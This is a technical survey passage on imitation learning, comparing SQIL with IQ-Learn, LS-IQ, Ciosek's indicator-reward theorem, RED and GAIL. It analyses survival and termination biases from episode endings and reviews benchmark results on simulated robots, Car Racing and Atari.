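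Karimi and Ebadzadeh's objective keeps the linear return terms, so completing the square gives targets of λ_E + 1/(2c) for expert data and λ_π − 1/(2c) for agent data, where c is the weight on both penalties. In an ablation, they learned either λ_E or λ_π and set the other to 0. On a simulated four-legged robot, learning only λ_E worked better than learning only λ_π, but both versions declined over time. The ablation does not test SQIL's pair of rewards, because when only λ_E is learned, the agent's target is −1/(2c) instead of 0.

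### Whether SQIL is a special case

SQIL is not a special case of IQ-Learn's published objective. Turning IQ-Learn's objective into SQIL's requires adding a squared penalty on the agent's data, which bounds the reward, and deleting the starting value, which changes the reward from 2D − 1 to D.

The claim is closer to true for LS-IQ, and it does not depend on equal weights. For any α between 0 and 1, SQIL with λ_samp = (1−α)/α has the effective reward

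D_α = α d_E/(α d_E + (1−α) d_π),

and LS-IQ's is r_min + (r_max − r_min) D_α, where r_max and r_min are its two targets. The difference r_max − r_min equals 1/(2cα(1−α)). Choosing c = 1/(2α(1−α)) makes it 1, so that the two rewards differ only by a constant. In a task without episode endings, SQIL then has the same optimal policy as LS-IQ at the same temperature.

This equivalence holds only for LS-IQ's basic +1/−1 form, without the regularization critic, fixed expert targets or clipping, and only when both methods use the same data and policy update. Under those conditions, SQIL is a shifted and rescaled form of basic LS-IQ, but it is inaccurate to say that SQIL minimizes a χ² divergence.

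In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, the implementations of SQIL and IQ-Learn use the same actor update and the same pair of Q-networks, and differ mainly in the critic loss. The paper describes IQ-Learn's loss as a χ² divergence between the implied rewards on expert data and on combined data. Strictly, the divergence compares how often the expert and the agent visit each state-action pair, and the implied rewards are used to estimate it.

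### Why IQ-Learn depends on regularization

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, study what is left of IQ-Learn without its entropy bonus and reward penalty. The objective becomes

L(π, Q) = E_E[Q(s,a) − Σ π(a'|s) Q(s,a')],

where the sum runs over actions a'. It measures how much better the expert's action is than the policy's, according to Q. IQ-Learn first finds the best policy for a given Q and then improves Q. Moulin and colleagues argue that the resulting function of Q can be highly nonsmooth and hard to optimize, which would explain why IQ-Learn relies so heavily on regularization.

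The problem appears even with two actions. If the expert takes action 1, minimizing L over policies leaves the smaller of 0 and Q₁ − Q₂. This function is flat when action 1 is ahead, has a slope of 1 when it is behind, and has a corner where the two are tied. Setting every Q-value to 0 already maximizes it, although the policy has learned nothing. An entropy bonus rounds off the corner, but the curvature there is 1/(4τ), so the corner gets sharper as the temperature τ falls. Garg and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 for most tasks and 0.0001 for Atari, which give curvatures of 25 and 2,500.

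Moulin and colleagues reverse the order in their algorithm, SPOIL. In each round, SPOIL chooses Q to expose the current policy's worst shortfall, then moves the policy a small step toward actions with high Q-values. It returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. If every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, on the order of 1/ε² expert samples are enough for SPOIL to come within ε of the expert's average reward. For general function classes, the order is 1/ε⁴. Unlike the standard guarantees for cloning, neither result assumes anything about the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues see no clear way to prove a similar result for the function that IQ-Learn optimizes.

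The criticism does not carry over directly to SQIL. SQIL's loss has squared errors with nonzero targets, so it has no flat region where all Q-values are equal. At low temperatures, V(s') has a similar corner, but semi-gradient updates do not differentiate V(s'). SPOIL's guarantees do not apply to SQIL either, because SQIL does not optimize L.

### What the penalty identifies

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows why the objective J cannot determine what the expert wants, although IQ-Learn presents the implied reward as an estimate of this. Adding any function b(s) of the state to Q(s,a) leaves the policy unchanged but changes the implied reward by b(s) − γE[b(s')]. Averaged over the expert's data, this change is (1−γ)E[b(s₀)], which cancels the change in the starting-value term. The sum of the first two terms of J therefore doesn't depend on b. Only the squared penalty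 does, and it favors small rewards whether or not they are the true ones.

For example, suppose there is one state, both actions lead back to it, and the expert takes action 1 in 80 percent of its choices. At temperature 1, this behavior shows only that action 1's reward is higher by log 4, or 1.386. The true rewards could be 1.386 and 0, or 11.386 and 10. With a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn fits the behavior exactly and picks the rewards whose squares have the smallest average on the expert's data, 0.277 and −1.109. To resolve this ambiguity, Kang assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known, which fixes the level of Q there.

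There is even less reason to treat SQIL's implied reward as the expert's, since at the optimum it is D, a comparison of visit frequencies. Yet when Garg and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true ones over whole episodes of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. These figures are compatible with Kang's argument because correlation is unaffected by shifts and changes of scale, and when γ is close to 1, the terms b(s) − γb(s') largely cancel over an episode. A learned reward can therefore rank whole episodes correctly while assigning the wrong reward to individual steps.

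## Deterministic experts and the proof that a constant reward suffices

SQIL's links to behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning explain where its loss comes from, but they don't guarantee that its policy will be close to the expert's. The nearest guarantee is for a simpler, related method. In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Kamil Ciosek gives the agent a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the expert data and 0 for all others, whether the expert or the agent visits the pair. This indicator reward stays the same throughout training, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. Ciosek proves that with enough data from a suitable expert, the resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the expert.

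### The theorem

The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it uses the undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run. Let ρ_E and ρ_I be the long-run fractions of time that the expert and the imitation learner spend on each state-action pair. Ciosek measures the distance between them by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ_E and ρ_I give to the same set of pairs.

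There are three assumptions:

- The expert always takes the same action in a given state.
- Under the expert's policy, every state is reachable from every other, and the visits do not follow a fixed cycle.
- The same is true under the learner's policy.

The second assumption means that the expert's starting state matters less and less over time. The mixing time τ_mix is the number of steps until, from any start, the distribution over states is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution in total variation. If |S| is the number of states and the expert data contain

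N ≥ max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} τ_mix³/η²

transitions, then with probability at least 1−δ the distance between ρ_I and ρ_E is at most η. The learner's average reward is then also within η of the expert's, for any true reward between 0 and 1. N counts only expert data. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the indicator reward, however much practice that takes.

### How the proof works

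1. Under the indicator reward, the expert would lose reward only on pairs that are missing from the data. With enough data, these pairs make up a small share κ of the expert's behavior, so the expert would earn 1−κ per step.
2. The learner's policy is optimal for this reward, so it earns at least as much. At most a share κ of its steps go unrewarded.
3. Because the expert is deterministic, the learner can earn a reward in a state only by taking the expert's action. During a run of rewarded steps it therefore follows the expert's policy, and its state distribution approaches the expert's. Ciosek bounds the true reward lost in one run, relative to the expert's average, by 4τ_mix in total, however long the run lasts.
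4. Each unrewarded step starts at most one new run. Counting a loss of 1 for the unrewarded step and 4τ_mix for the run, the average loss per step is at most κ(1 + 4τ_mix).
5. This bound holds for every true reward between 0 and 1, including one that is 1 on an arbitrary set of pairs and 0 elsewhere. It therefore also bounds the total variation distance.

For example, if τ_mix is 2 and the learner earns an indicator reward of 0.99 per step, its true reward is at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 below the expert's. This check requires an estimate of the mixing time but no access to the true reward.

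Step 3 has a gap that is easy to repair. Ciosek treats the states in runs of a given length as typical of the expert's behavior, but the length of a run depends on which states the learner reaches. For instance, if the learner disagrees with the expert only in state B, no run ever contains B. A standard argument about perturbed Markov chains avoids the problem. Each disagreement shifts the distribution of the next state. The effect of that shift fades under the expert's policy and adds up to at most 2τ_mix over all later steps. The distance between ρ_I and ρ_E is then at most κ(1 + 2τ_mix), which is tighter than the theorem requires, so the theorem still holds.

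### How much data the bound requires

Suppose there are 100 states, the mixing time is 2, and the learner should be within η = 0.1 of the expert with 95 percent probability. The maximum in the formula is 80,000, since the other term, 450 log(2/0.05), is about 1,660. The bound is then 80,000 × 8/0.01, or 64 million transitions, even though a deterministic expert with 100 states has only 100 state-action pairs to demonstrate.

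This number is large mostly because of the method of proof. Ciosek bounds the missing share κ by the distance between the frequencies in the data and ρ_E, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the indicator reward depends only on which pairs occur, not on how often. If the transitions were independent draws, the expected missing share would be at most |S|/(2.718N). About 3,300 draws would bring this expected share down to 0.1/9, the level that step 4 requires, and about 66,000 would keep the actual share below that level with 95 percent probability. Successive transitions are correlated, so a real dataset would have to be somewhat larger. The theorem is good evidence that the indicator reward works in the limit of many demonstrations, but its bound is a poor guide to how many to collect.

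The bound also grows with the cube of the mixing time. If τ_mix is 20 instead of 2, the bound rises to 64 billion. Ciosek warns that the bound can be very loose for experts that mix slowly, and advises against using the method in safety-critical settings without checking the assumptions.

The theorem also does not show that the indicator reward needs less data than cloning. In finite problems with |S| states and episodes of H steps, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that cloning loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N in reward per episode, where N is the number of demonstrated episodes. If the expert randomizes, the bound grows only by a factor of log N. Cloning's error bound therefore falls as 1/N, while Ciosek's bound falls as 1/√N, though the settings differ too much to compare the two directly. Like SQIL, the indicator reward has an advantage over cloning because it gives the agent an incentive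 to return to demonstrated states.

### Experts that randomize

The expert's determinism is the only assumption that Ciosek says cannot be relaxed. Any fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so it cannot guarantee that an optimal learner matches a stochastic expert.

For example, suppose there is one state, and the expert takes action 1 in 99 percent of its choices and action 2, a mistake, in the rest. Once both actions are in the data, both have a reward of 1, so a learner that always makes the mistake is optimal, although its distance from the expert is 0.99. More data makes this problem more likely. After 10 expert choices, there is a 90 percent chance that the mistake has not occurred and still has a reward of 0. After 1,000 choices, the chance is about 0.004 percent. Other fixed rewards don't solve the problem. If action 1 has the higher reward, the optimal learner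 always takes it, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, however, rewards that differ by log 99, or about 4.6, make the expert's 99/1 policy the only optimal one. But choosing those rewards requires knowing the expert's probabilities, which *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) estimates by first cloning the expert.

### Why the theorem does not cover SQIL

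SQIL differs from Ciosek's method in three ways that matter for the proof. It labels transitions by who generated them, its effective reward changes with the agent's behavior, and its policy also maximizes entropy. The table shows the effect of the first two in the one-state example, where the expert takes action 2 only 1 percent of the time.

| Action | How often the agent takes it | Indicator reward | SQIL's effective reward, λ_samp = 1 |
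|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 99% (as the expert does) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1% (as the expert does) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Always | 1 | 0.0099 |

Under SQIL, even a perfect imitator has an effective reward of only 0.5, so step 1 of the proof fails. Without a high reward, long runs of agreement are not guaranteed. But the changing reward discourages the agent from repeating the expert's rare mistake, which the indicator reward cannot do.

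Ciosek credits SQIL with not needing to estimate which state-action pairs the expert would visit, but says it has no theoretical guarantees. Reddy and colleagues had left open whether SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, and no later proof appears to settle this for the algorithm as people run it. In the closest later theory, Al-Hafez and colleagues derive fixed rewards for the expert and the agent from LS-IQ's objective.

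One step of Ciosek's proof does apply to the idealized version of SQIL described earlier, in which the policy at a fixed point is optimal for its own effective reward, D = d_E/(d_E + d_π).

1. The policy therefore earns at least as much reward plus entropy bonus as the expert would: Σ d_π D + τH(d_π) ≥ Σ d_E D + τH(d_E).
2. The entropy H is between 0 and log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Rearranging gives Σ (d_E − d_π) D ≤ τ log|A|.
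3. The left side equals ½ Σ (d_E − d_π)²/(d_E + d_π), which is never less than the square of the total variation distance.

The distance between the idealized agent and the expert is therefore at most √(τ log|A|). With two actions, this bound is 0.083 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.83 at a temperature of 1, where it is too loose to be very informative. The actual distance at temperature 1 was 0.353 in the earlier example of an expert that always takes the same action. If the frequencies in the demonstrations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the bound becomes ε + √(ε + τ log|A|).

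This result requires neither a deterministic expert nor fast mixing, and it gives the idealized method a guarantee at low temperatures. However, it applies only to fixed points and does not show that training reaches one. It also does not account for old data in the buffer or neural network errors.

### Ciosek's experiments

In continuous problems, an agent almost never repeats a demonstrated pair exactly, so the indicator reward would nearly always be 0. Ciosek therefore uses 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair. A pair at distance 0.1 gets a reward of 0.99, and one at distance 1 gets 0. The theorem no longer applies, because a policy that is slightly wrong at every step can earn almost full reward even if its small errors have serious consequences.

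Ciosek compared this method with SQIL, GAIL, GMMIL and cloning on four simulated robots (Hopper, Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah). GMMIL, like GAIL, also updates its reward during training. All the methods except cloning used SAC and practiced for 500,000 steps, and each experiment used five random seeds. With 16 expert episodes, every method except cloning worked well. With fewer, performance declined at different rates. GMMIL needed more expert data than the others on Hopper and Walker, while Ciosek's method needed the least to reach top performance on Ant. In a timing test on Hopper, cloning took 17 seconds, SQIL 95 minutes, Ciosek's method 99 minutes, GAIL 214 minutes and GMMIL 449 minutes.

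These results support fixed rewards as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation, but they show little difference between Ciosek's method and SQIL. With 16 episodes, the two learned at similar speeds on three of the four robots. Ciosek's method has a practical advantage, though, because the reward its agent collects is informative, while SQIL's agent always collects 0. During the first 50,000 steps on Hopper, the reward in Ciosek's method had a nearly linear relationship with the true reward.

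### Random expert distillation

*Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the indicator reward in a thought experiment. With a deterministic expert and a small set of actions, an agent could find the rewarded action in each state by trial and error. With continuous actions, it would be unlikely to find the expert's exact action, and all other actions would look equally bad. The paper's method, random expert distillation (RED), instead estimates how close a state-action pair is to the support of the expert's policy, which is the set of pairs the expert might visit.

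RED uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. The prediction error L(s,a) is small near those pairs and usually larger elsewhere. The reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σ L(s,a)),

where σ is a constant chosen so that most demonstrated pairs have a reward close to 1. With σ = 10, an error of 0.005 gives a reward of 0.95 and an error of 0.3 gives 0.05. After the predictor has finished training, the reward stays fixed while the agent learns.

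Wang and colleagues compared RED with GAIL on five simulated control tasks, using four expert trajectories for each. The table gives the average episode reward and its spread over 50 evaluation runs.

| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reacher | −32.4 ± 39.8 | −10.4 ± 5.2 |
| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 |
| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 |

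RED was more consistent on every task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its fixed reward. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward may encourage more exploration.

In a driving simulation with one human demonstration and a track length of 7,485, RED covered an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, compared with 1,033 for behavioral cloning and 795 for GAIL. All the policies started from cloning, but RED also had a penalty for ending an episode far from the expert's behavior, so the fixed reward may not explain the whole difference.

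Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a randomizing expert's support may cover every possible state-action pair, which would make the ideal reward the same everywhere, but they argue that cloning should work if the data are plentiful enough for this to happen. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. According to *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), RED may also struggle when the agent's initial behavior is far from the expert's. The method in that paper estimates the distributions of both the agent's and the expert's behavior, which brings back the kind of comparison that SQIL and GAIL make.

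### Other routes to constant rewards

Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control*, started from adversarial imitation but removed the learned reward and estimated the value of each state-action pair directly from off-policy data. Their algorithm was competitive with GAIL and needed far less interaction with the environment. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a constant-reward method derived from a different formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. They see the independent development of this method and RED as a sign that constant rewards are promising. This reasonably supports imitation without a discriminator, but supports SQIL's particular labels more weakly, since RED's reward varies between state-action pairs and does not depend on who visited them.

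Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, derived rewards of 1 and 0 from the assumption that the expert is deterministic. If the expert's action is known in every state, such rewards work because always taking that action earns 1 at every step, the maximum, and any departure from it lowers the total by at least 1. Since the expert's action is known only in demonstrated states, Sun and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated actions from random ones in those states. An agent transition receives a reward of 1 if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.8 of matching the expert, and 0 otherwise. Unlike SQIL's labels, these rewards can credit the agent for successful imitation.

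When Sun and colleagues removed the classifier and gave all agent transitions a reward of 0, as SQIL does, training soon leveled off or collapsed, and did so sooner with fewer demonstrations. Even at the best stopping point, chosen using the true reward, the policy fell short of the expert. This version had a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, and its demonstrations came from stochastic experts, so it tested neither SQIL itself nor a deterministic expert. The result does suggest that rewarding the agent's transitions by source, without checking whether they match the expert's, can make training unstable.

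## Episode endings and the bias of non-negative rewards

Ciosek's theorem assumes that episodes never end, and SQIL's close match with LS-IQ also holds only under that condition. Many tasks do end, in success, as when a lander touches down, or in failure, as when a walking robot falls. In these tasks, the overall level of the rewards matters as well as the differences between them.

If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every Q-value, so the softmax policy stays the same. If an episode ends after T more steps, it adds only c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, an episode with 10 steps left gains 9.6 and one with 100 steps left gains 63.4. A positive constant therefore favors long episodes, and a negative one favors short episodes.

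Standard reinforcement learning code gives an ended episode a value of zero. Under this convention, a reward that is never negative creates a survival bias, because the agent can only gain by continuing. A reward that is never positive creates the opposite, a termination bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how strong these effects can be in adversarial imitation. In one experiment, GAIL's discriminator was frozen at an output of 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the simulated robot Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioral cloning did, because hopping well and staying upright largely coincide. On robot-arm tasks that reward speed, GAIL with the same positive form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

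### The step-back example

SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 are never negative, so SQIL also has a survival bias. A small problem that Kostrikov and colleagues used to analyze GAIL shows how large the bias is. In that problem, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then finishes the task, but an agent in state 2 can also step back to state 1.

While the labels stay at 1 and 0, finishing from state 2 pays 1. Stepping back pays 0, but the agent can then repeat the expert's move to state 2 for a reward of 1, and step back again. Doing this forever is worth

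0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + ... = γ/(1−γ²),

which is 49.7 at γ = 0.99. Even a single detour before finishing raises the total from 1 to 1.97. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyze the same loop for any fixed positive reward on expert actions and 0 on all others. They find that looping beats finishing once γ exceeds about 0.618, and nearly all practical values are higher.

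The effective reward falls as the agent's data becomes more like the expert's, but the incentive to loop remains. For a perfect imitator with λ_samp = 1, both expert actions have an effective reward of 0.5. Finishing is then worth 0.5 and looping 24.9, the same ratio as before. If the agent loops instead, the move to state 2 makes up half of its transitions, as it does for the expert, so the effective reward for that move is still 0.5. Finishing becomes rare in the agent's data, which raises its effective reward, but never above 1, so looping is still worth about 25 times as much. λ_samp would have to be about 49 to make finishing the better choice.

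Longer demonstrations further weaken the incentive to loop. In a 100-step demonstration, each move is 1 percent of the expert's data. If an agent repeats the last move before the finish forever, that move is half of the agent's data, and its effective reward drops to 0.0196. This makes the loop worth 0.98, slightly less than finishing. But if the agent can retrace its path, it can walk back ten steps and repeat all ten moves. Each move is then 5 percent of the agent's data and has an effective reward of 0.167, so the longer loop is worth 7.9.

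The entropy bonus adds to the survival bias when actions are discrete, because the agent receives it only while the episode continues. With four actions in every state, temperature 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that acts uniformly at random forever gets a total discounted entropy bonus of (log 4)/(1−γ), or about 139, in addition to any reward.

### Biased and unbiased GAIL

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias in GAIL by adding an absorbing state, marked by an extra input, to the end of each finished episode. The discriminator learns a reward for this state. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, the reward is high because being in the state looks like expert behavior. Reddy and colleagues used this corrected GAIL in their main comparisons and put the original, biased version in an appendix.

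The biased versions of GAIL did well where their bias suited the task. In the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent receives an end-of-episode signal whenever it loses a life, and the biased GAIL used an always-positive reward that encouraged the agent to stay alive. The biased GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout and roughly tied with it on Space Invaders, while SQIL beat the corrected GAIL on both. In Lunar Lander, the biased GAIL used an always-negative reward, which encouraged the agent to end the episode. From the shifted starting position, the biased GAIL succeeded 98 percent of the time, SQIL 89 percent and the corrected GAIL 67 percent. From the usual start, the biased GAIL scored 95 percent, SQIL 88 percent and the corrected GAIL 93 percent.

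A helpful reward bias was not always enough for GAIL to succeed. In Car Racing with a shifted start, GAIL scored −91 with the bias and −97 with the bias corrected, while SQIL scored 375. Reddy and colleagues suggest that training a discriminator on images may have been too hard for the bias to matter.

The SQIL paper reasonably calls the biased version of GAIL's advantage accidental and the comparison with it unfair. But the same argument applies to SQIL, because its rewards also favor survival. Its lead over the corrected GAIL on Breakout and Space Invaders may come partly from that bias. Lunar Lander is better evidence for SQIL, because success there requires the episode to end.

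Reddy and colleagues point out that SQIL learns no reward function, so it cannot learn a reward for the absorbing state and implicitly sets that reward to zero. Because SQIL worked both in tasks where ending the episode is always bad and in tasks where success requires ending it, they suggest that SQIL is not sensitive to the value of this reward. This evidence is indirect, because they kept the terminal reward at zero in every experiment and did not test other values.

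The step-back example leaves SQIL's success in Lunar Lander unexplained. The decay in reward cannot explain it, because with λ_samp = 10⁻⁶ the effective reward of expert actions stays close to 1. The small weight may instead have helped by slowing how fast the agent learns the value of stepping back. That value comes only from the agent's own transitions, so in a table of Q-values it would grow about a million times more slowly than the values on the demonstrated path. The delay would be smaller with a neural network, which generalizes between the two. Climbing and descending again along the expert's path may also be hard in Lunar Lander. Success rates alone do not show whether SQIL's remaining failures were crashes or landers that stayed in the air.

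### LS-IQ's correction

Al-Hafez and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Reddy and colleagues about terminal values. They argue that a method with fixed rewards should apply them in the absorbing state as well. An agent that earns r at every step there has a value of

V(s_A) = r/(1−γ),

where r is the expert's label if the final transition came from a demonstration and the agent's label if it came from the agent. The target for a final transition is therefore r + γr/(1−γ), which simplifies to r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and labels of +1 and −1, an expert ending has a target of 100 and an agent ending has a target of −100. IQ-Learn and uncorrected LS-IQ give an ended episode a value of zero, so their targets would be only 1 and −1.

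Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the correction on a point mass that starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never enters one. IQ-Learn's treatment of endings made the penalty for ending in a red area too small, so the agent did not reach the goal consistently. The agent solved the task with the corrected value.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also ran an ablation on a simulated humanoid, with labels of +2 and −2. With the correction, the Q-values of the agent's falls approached −200, and the agent learned to walk. Without it, these Q-values averaged between −2 and −6, and some random seeds failed. In the failed runs, ordinary steps had average Q-values close to or below those of falls, so the agent had little or no incentive to avoid falling. When they also removed the limits on Q-value targets, the values exploded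 and the results varied widely. They describe this last version as equivalent to SQIL with symmetric reward targets.

These tests support the correction for symmetric labels, but they do not show that SQIL with labels of 1 and 0 has the same problem. Both tests involve a termination bias, which comes from negative labels. In SQIL, the agent's label is 0, so a fall is worth 0/(1−γ) = 0 with or without the correction.

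### The correction with labels of 1 and 0

For SQIL, the correction changes only the target for endings in the demonstrations, raising it from 1 to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. It has no effect if the expert never ends an episode, as in most walking tasks. Reddy and colleagues' claim is therefore sound for tasks in which ending always means failure, but doubtful for tasks that end in success, where the usual target of 1 is 99 too low.

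The table compares several labelings at γ = 0.99 without entropy, assuming that expert actions have an effective reward halfway between the two labels. The middle columns are for the step-back example. The last two are for a walking task in which the agent has stumbled and can either spend ten steps recovering and then follow the expert forever, or fall at once and end the episode.

| Expert and agent labels | Finish | Step back forever | Recover | Fall |
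|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 24.9 | 45.2 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | −50.3 | −9.6 | −1 |
| 0 and −1 | −0.5 | −75.1 | −54.8 | −1 |
| 1 and 0, corrected | 50 | 24.9 | 45.2 | 0 |
| 1 and −1, corrected | 0 | −50.3 | −9.6 | −100 |

Without the correction, labels of 1 and 0 make the agent avoid finishing, and both label pairs that include a negative value make it prefer to fall. The correction makes finishing and recovering the better choices in either case. It in effect turns an episodic task into an endless one, so adding a constant to both labels is harmless again.

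However, the correction can make the Q-value for finishing much noisier. When the agent finishes as often as the expert, the target for that final step is randomly either 100 or 0. In a tabular learner with a step size of 0.1, the Q-value would then fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 11.5, a hundred times as much as with targets of 1 and 0. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a similar closed-form value with their learned rewards and found it much less stable than learning the absorbing state's value step by step. The correction also rules out γ = 1, which the derivation from regularized cloning requires.

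At temperature 1, the correction may be too small. Finishing with a value of 50 or even 100 is worth less than the 139 that random behavior with four actions can earn from entropy. Giving the absorbing state the same entropy bonus, so that its value is (r + log|A|)/(1−γ) for |A| actions, would remove this advantage of continuing, and a low temperature would make it small.

### Other remedies and fairer tests

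A simpler remedy is to change the sign of the reward. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, note that positive rewards can keep a robot from completing a manipulation task, because completion ends the episode. Coherent soft imitation learning, the method they build on, can avoid this by subtracting the maximum reward so that every reward is negative. For SQIL, the equivalent labels would be 0 and −1. These suit tasks that can end only in success, but as the table shows, they would encourage a walking robot to fall.

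Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1−D), where D is the discriminator's output. They tested it in small grid worlds, some with several possible endings. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Agents trained with their reward succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, which is about the rate of choosing a door at random. They attribute the low rate to the single absorbing state, which earns the same reward after any ending. The results come from only three training seeds, but the gap is large. LS-IQ's correction instead attaches the value to the final transition, so in SQIL it would reward opening the red door and not the others, provided that the Q-network could tell the doors apart.

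Biases of this kind also make benchmark scores hard to interpret. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second. A third succeeded only in the second task. Freire and colleagues did not test SQIL.

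The imitation library's documentation recommends evaluating imitation methods only on fixed-length episodes. Its maintainers argue that in common tasks such as CartPole, where the episode ends when the pole falls, an agent can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. SQIL's constant rewards supply that information from the start, so CartPole, which the library uses for its SQIL example, is a weak test of imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues' correction lets all methods exploit the endings equally, but the endings still reveal something about the task. With a fixed length, a demonstration can continue after the expert succeeds, and SQIL gives those later steps a reward of 1 too. This largely removes the penalty for finishing, without any special treatment of absorbing states.

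## Measured performance and late-training decline

Published results for SQIL vary widely. In 2026 benchmarks alone, its success rate ranged from near the expert's in simulated mazes to zero in robotic manipulation.

### Recent benchmarks

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* tests SQIL on long mazes in which the imitator cannot see everything the expert saw. In one, a four-legged robot does not observe its orientation and has only a compass, whose reading also depends on a hidden wind. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but the wind changes at test time, which breaks the correlation. Methods that used every available input almost never reached the goal. Without the misleading inputs, SQIL and IQ-Learn reached about 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average, and on some tasks did better than the expert.

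Cloning and GAIL received the same corrected inputs but did worse as the mazes got longer. The table gives their success as a percentage of the expert's.

| Maze | Steps in a successful episode | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | About 300 | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| Four-legged robot, large | About 700 | 71.2 | 13.1 |
| Humanoid, medium | Over 1,000 | 30.8 | 0 |

This would be expected from SQIL's design. Cloned policies drift off the expert's path and cannot return to it. GAIL learned on-policy, so it had to reach the later parts of the maze before it could learn anything about them from its discriminator, while SQIL replays complete demonstrations from the start. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constant reward, though, because GAIL also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

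*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) reports much worse results. On tasks from ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation problems, SQIL and all the other baselines had no success over five random seeds. Only the paper's own method, which chooses practice goals to suit the agent's current ability, made progress. The tasks were too hard for every baseline, so the results do not rank SQIL against the other baselines.

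Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, criticize the usual benchmarks, including CartPole, the MuJoCo robot simulations and Atari games, because agents face the same conditions in testing as in training. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle new situations. They propose a maze generator that keeps the training and test layouts separate. The original SQIL experiments partly address this problem by changing the starting position, but the agent practices from the new position before the test. The experiments therefore measure whether it can learn to recover through practice, which is easier than coping with a situation it has never met.

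### Car Racing, Atari and MuJoCo

In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues gave each method 20 demonstrations from a pre-trained expert. In the harder version, the car started perpendicular to the track, a position unlike any in the demonstrations. The table shows the average reward over 100 episodes after training, with standard errors over three seeds.

| Method | Rotated start | Normal start |
|---|---|---|
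| Expert | 480 ± 11 | 704 ± 79 |
| SQIL | 375 ± 19 | 704 ± 6 |
| Behavioral cloning | −45 ± 18 | 698 ± 10 |
| GAIL | −97 ± 3 | −66 ± 8 |
| Random actions | −21 ± 56 | −68 ± 4 |

From the normal start, SQIL and behavioral cloning scored too close together to tell which was better. From the rotated start, the cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass and scored no better than random actions. SQIL learned to turn sharply through the grass, straighten out on the road and then drive like the expert. Its score was about 79 percent of the way from the random score to the expert's.

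GAIL used the same deep Q-learning algorithm as SQIL here, so the difference between them comes mainly from the reward. But GAIL was a weak baseline in this game, since it also failed from the normal start, where plain behavioral cloning nearly matched the expert, so the result against cloning is stronger evidence for SQIL.

On the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, with 20 demonstrations and three seeds, SQIL outperformed both behavioral cloning and the version of GAIL without a bias about episode endings.

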